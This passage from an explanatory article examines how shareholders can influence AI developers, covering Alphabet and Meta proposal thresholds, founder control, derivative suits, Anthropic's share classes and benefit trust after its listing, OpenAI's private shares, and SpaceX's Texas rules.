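The founders' votes also count towards the thresholds for refiling a proposal, which Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC* gives as percentages of the shares voted for and against. At Alphabet, Class B shares account for about two-thirds of the votes cast, so a filer needs roughly three times as much support from outside shareholders. A proposal must win 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three, which is about 16%, 47% and 78% of the outside vote. Meta's numbers are almost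 the same. The founders can therefore prevent a proposal from being refiled even when nearly half of the outside vote supports it.

This has probably happened to the AI data proposal. Alphabet's shareholders voted on it in 2025 and 2026, and its 12.3% support in the second vote was below the 15% threshold. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says the proposal can return in 2027, but misstates the rule by applying the 15% threshold only after three years. Meta's version also falls short. Shareholders can resubmit the proposal for equal votes at both companies, because its support exceeds even the 25% threshold.

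Companies don't have to use this power. Glass Lewis reports that Alphabet tried to exclude one proposal in each of the past two years, and that Meta tried to exclude none in 2026. A board that is certain to win a vote has less reason to keep proposals off the ballot, so the AI data proposal may reappear anyway, unless the SEC first abolishes the rule, as it plans to.

### What a losing vote can still do

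A defeated proposal might still change a company through publicity, pressure on directors or private talks. The votes on Meta's dual-class shares are a good test of this because outside shareholders have strongly supported equal voting rights. The filers estimated that support at 84% in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and at 88% in 2025. The structure is still in place after another large outside majority in 2026. If that much support can't move the board, 38% support for a report on AI data is unlikely to.

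Votes against directors are no more threatening, since they may embarrass directors but don't endanger their jobs. An Alphabet nominee who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, but the founders' votes count toward that majority. John Hennessy, who chairs the board, won 85% in the official count, which includes the founders' votes, but only about 54% of the outside vote. At Meta, where a vote withheld from a director has no effect on the outcome, John Elkann kept his seat with an estimated 44.6% of the outside vote. AI probably had little to do with his low support, because he had missed more board and committee meetings than most of his colleagues.

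Talks between shareholders and the companies are harder to judge because they are private. Meta reports meeting more than 50 shareholders who together own about 40% of its shares, and lists AI among the main topics. Alphabet describes regular contact with institutions that hold a significant part of its stock. Other shareholders can email the board through the corporate secretary, but they don't get the automatic access to directors that some advocates of holding shares describe. A small investor's best route into these talks is probably through a pension fund or fund manager that already takes part.

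### The committee that came from a lawsuit

Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it the following spring in opposing the proposal on AI oversight. The proposal could not have prompted the board to create the committee, because the filers complain in it about changes made to the committee's charter in October 2025, so they wrote it after the committee existed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* is therefore wrong to treat the committee's creation as the one case in which a proposal influenced the company, before shareholders voted.

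The committee came from a lawsuit. In 2021 two public pension funds, from Detroit and from Bucks County in Pennsylvania, used their rights as shareholders to demand internal board documents. They then brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, alleging that the board had failed to oversee Google's exposure to antitrust cases. The funds' lawyers at Scott+Scott described the settlement in *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025). It required the new committee, a compliance programme and $500 million of spending over ten years. Alphabet also told the judge, in *Defendants’ Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), that the settlement would require it to create the committee. The court entered its final judgment in October 2025 and kept the power to enforce the terms, as Bloomberg Law's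 *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reported.

The reform may be smaller than it sounds. The lawyers who called it historic were also asking the court to approve their fees. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), the judge noted that the $500 million was a total that included money Alphabet might have spent anyway. The committee met once in 2025. The filers of the AI oversight proposal say that the October changes removed a formal duty, adopted by Alphabet in 2020, to oversee civil and human rights. The board replies that all the directors together oversee AI, including its effects on human rights.

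Even so, the suit achieved something that no AI proposal at Alphabet has. Only a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, and founders can't vote it down, which is a reason to keep some shares in a company that its founders control. A similar case against Meta over privacy ended in a $190 million settlement in 2025.

However, lawsuits are a poor defence against future catastrophes. The Alphabet case took almost five years, even though the funds' lawyers could draw on more than a million pages that Google had already given to the Texas attorney general. The lawyers also had to argue that directors had breached their duties, and a board that takes a lawful gamble on a dangerous AI system may not have breached any. If the gamble fails, a settlement will come too late to prevent the harm.

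### The case for founder control

NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, which filed the proposals for equal votes at both companies, argues that founders take the public's money without giving the public an equal say. It notes that Page and Brin still control Alphabet even though they no longer run it. Alphabet's board replies that its share structure protects the company from short-term pressure and lets managers "take calculated risks in furtherance of maximizing long-term returns". Meta's board also says its share structure helps the company focus on the long term.

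Neither board mentions AI safety here, but the same protection could cover a founder who delayed a profitable model or spent billions making it safer. If every share had one vote, investors angry about the lost profit could replace directors, as Engine No. 1 did at ExxonMobil. At Alphabet or Meta, they would need the founders' consent. They could still sue, but would probably lose if the founder had defended the decision as good for the company's long-term value.

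This protection is useful only if the founder wants to be careful. Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta, close to the stake of the 13% holder in the earlier worked example, who would vote for safety only if he gave other people's dollars at least 6% of the weight he gave his own. For Page, who owns about 3% of Alphabet, the threshold is 1.6%. Both thresholds are far above the small investor's, so in theory giving every share an equal vote should lead to safer decisions. In practice, however, most outside owners have voted against even asking these companies for a report.

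Founder control also removes a possible check on AI development. According to NorthStar's proposal, Meta lost $214 billion of market value in October 2025 after investors became alarmed by its AI spending. Those investors were worried about their returns, but some people who fear advanced AI would also have liked Meta to spend less on it. Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes, so he could ignore both groups.

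## Anthropic and SpaceX, newly listed under founder control

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, had listed in June. Founders dominate both companies, as they do Alphabet and Meta, but Anthropic's seven co-founders share control with an independent trust.

### Who decides what at Anthropic

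Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
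| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects three of the seven directors. The Class F share has enough votes to decide it alone, and issuing more stock can't dilute that voting power. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing warns Class A holders their votes will usually have no effect on the result.

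People who bought in the offering have much less than 49.9% of the general vote. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has roughly 17 to 18 billion shares, and at least a third of them are Class N. The 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering therefore carry about 5% of the vote. The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which adds roughly 7 percentage points to their 50.1%.

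Owning Amazon or Alphabet shares doesn't get around this. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, but all of those shares are Class N. Suppliers that invested in Anthropic do have contractual rights, such as conditions on when it can draw their financing. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

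The trust elects the other four directors. Its trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves, so shareholders have no say in who serves. At the time of the filing, the trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

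Accounts of the trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that it can stop company decisions, while Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing denies it any authority over strategy or daily management. The trust's main power is probably indirect. To stop the release of a dangerous model, it would have to rely on the directors it had chosen, or replace them.

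### When other votes could count

A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the question. This will probably be rare, because seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority unless somebody abstains. A deadlock is more likely once a departure leaves an even number.

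The Class F share also lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three co-founders remain in the company that holds it. Co-founders can leave by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Five of the seven would have to leave, and perhaps some successors too. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan, describes an early draft in which successors also count toward the three.

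Even then, the trust would keep its board majority, because the Class T share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, reports that directors would also start serving staggered three-year terms, so public shareholders would need several annual meetings to replace the three they elect.

According to Mowshowitz, the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' share of that power presumably comes from their Class E stock. Investors used to have a similar power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could end the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) found no such mechanism in the company's pre-listing charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

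Whether a staff vote makes Anthropic safer depends on what the staff want. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). If Anthropic's trust ever tried to restrain the co-founders, the same could happen there, and employees would also have a formal vote, while public shareholders would have little influence.

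### Whether the founders have reason to be careful

In the earlier worked example, Zuckerberg would vote for the $1 billion safety measure only if he gave other people's dollars at least 6% of the weight he gave his own. For Page, the threshold was 1.6%. An Anthropic co-founder owns about 1.3% of the company, so the threshold would be about 0.6%. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would lower the threshold to close to 0.1%. They would keep their say over the Class F share, so control at Anthropic depends much less on wealth than it does at Meta. However, the calculation may put their threshold too low, because a founder who has promised shares to charity still has a reason to want a high share price.

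Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a kind of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore legally defend accepting a loss to shareholders to prevent greater harm to others, which directors of an ordinary Delaware company probably could not.

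The filing gives some examples of restraint, including limiting access to Mythos Preview (a model with strong hacking abilities) and deciding not to build image and video generators. But Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down by itself and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI research. Founder control protects the company from impatient shareholders but doesn't reduce this pressure from competitors.

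### Proposals and lawsuits

A public shareholder can still file a proposal, though not soon. Someone who bought $25,000 of Class A shares on the first day of trading will qualify on November 19, 2027. If Anthropic sends its first proxy statement in April 2027, proposals for the 2028 meeting will be due in December 2027, and that buyer can file just in time. If Anthropic sends it before about mid-March, the buyer must wait for the 2029 meeting.

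| Bought in November 2026 and held | Qualifies | First meeting, if proxy statements go out in April |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | November 2027 | 2028 |
| $15,000 | November 2028 | 2029 |
| $2,000 | November 2029 | 2030 |

This assumes that the SEC does not abolish Rule 14a-8 first. Even if the rule survives, the proposal would lose unless the co-founders supported it or deadlocked. Resubmitting it would be easier than at Alphabet, where a proposal that has already had three votes needs about 78% of the outside vote to be eligible again. At Anthropic it would need about half of the Class A vote, or somewhat more if many of those shares didn't vote.

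Delaware's corporation law also lets shareholders bring a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, claiming that the directors of a public benefit corporation failed to balance the interests they must weigh. At a listed company, the people suing must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's expected value at listing was $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30 billion, so the $2 million minimum applies. At the closing price on November 20, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach the minimum for a suit, which they can't do when filing a proposal.

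This is a reason for a group of worried investors to own Anthropic shares. Only shareholders can sue under the statute, so people whom the company's AI might harm can't. The founders can't vote a lawsuit down. But the legal test is lenient. A director passes if the decision was informed and disinterested, and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. A board that had studied a dangerous model carefully and released it anyway would probably win. Shareholders who think Anthropic gives up too much profit for safety can bring the same suit, and they may have more money for lawyers.

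The law also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated purpose. Anthropic's shareholders will get this report without a vote, whereas filers at Amazon or Alphabet often spend years asking for a report on a subject the board wants to avoid discussing. However, Anthropic's board chooses the standards it uses to measure success.

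### Buying in the offering or afterwards

Anthropic offered 956 million shares at $83 each, and existing holders offered another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). On November 20, Anthropic announced that the underwriters had bought a further 147 million shares from the company (Anthropic, 2026). About 98% of what buyers paid in the offering therefore went to Anthropic, before fees. The offering and a $26 billion private sale to seven technology companies together raised about $117 billion for Anthropic after costs.

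Anthropic says it will use the money from the offering for general purposes, including computing power. Zinner reports that nearly all of Anthropic's contractual commitments are for computing and infrastructure, and that about $70.7 billion of them fall due in the year after September 30. Investors who bought in the offering helped pay for larger AI systems, even if they bought because they feared such systems. One small order probably changed little, since someone else would have bought the shares at the same price.

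From November 19, anyone could buy the same shares on the Nasdaq. Anthropic receives none of the money from these purchases, but the shares carry the same votes and right to sue as those sold in the offering, and buyers wait at most a few days longer to file a proposal. So an investor who wanted only a voice at Anthropic had no reason to buy in the offering.

Large investors have more leverage before an offering than after it, because the company still needs their money. They can use that leverage against safety as well as for it. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation controlled by a body that is supposed to protect its mission, in its case a nonprofit foundation. A critic of that structure told Fortune that if it hurt the price of a future offering, OpenAI might ask state attorneys general to change their October 2025 agreement with the company. Investors who cared about safety could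 try to demand that OpenAI keep or strengthen its protections, but they would need enough money to affect the price.

### Private shares and OpenAI

OpenAI said on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed for a listing but that "it may be a while", according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investors' guide. Until a company lists, outsiders can usually invest only by joining a private funding round or buying shares from employees or earlier investors.

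Investors in private companies usually get fewer rights than investors in public ones. Rule 14a-8 generally doesn't apply to private companies, nor do the rules requiring listed companies to publish quarterly accounts. But large investors in a funding round can negotiate for financial information and sometimes for a board seat. Before Anthropic listed, its voting preferred shareholders, mostly investors of this kind, elected one of the seven directors. A writer called loops suspects that an unpublished agreement gave that director further powers.

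People who buy small private stakes second-hand rarely get any of this. Many buy through a special-purpose vehicle, a fund set up to hold shares in one company. The fund's manager receives whatever votes and information the shares carry.

The right to sue is also harder to use at a private company, because the $2 million alternative applies only to listed ones. OpenAI's shareholders would need 2% of its stock, which was worth $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation of its employee share sale in October 2025. A small investor who wants influence over OpenAI would do better to wait for the listing, or to campaign at Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and has one vote per share.

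### SpaceX

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June offering, before the underwriters' option, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion. According to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk, while Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven people. At Anthropic, four co-founders must normally agree before the Class F share can decide a vote, and they still can't choose most of the board. An investor in SpaceX therefore relies much more on Musk's judgment about AI than an investor in Anthropic does on any one person's.

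Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, also allows companies to restrict shareholders far more than Delaware does. Under a 2025 law, a listed Texas company can require shareholders who file a proposal to own at least $1 million or 3% of its voting shares, and to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Under the federal rule, shareholders can file with as little as $2,000 in shares and don't have to solicit anyone. If the SEC abolishes that rule, a Texas company that has adopted these requirements could block proposals from nearly every small investor.

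Texas also lets listed companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit. At SpaceX's offering valuation, a 3% minimum would be about $53 billion, more than 26,000 times the $2 million that Anthropic's shareholders need. The pension funds that sued Alphabet could not have met such a requirement. Shareholders can pool their stakes, but in a company whose founder holds so much of the stock, reaching 3% would take several of the world's largest fund managers, which have recently been reluctant even to vote for a report on AI.
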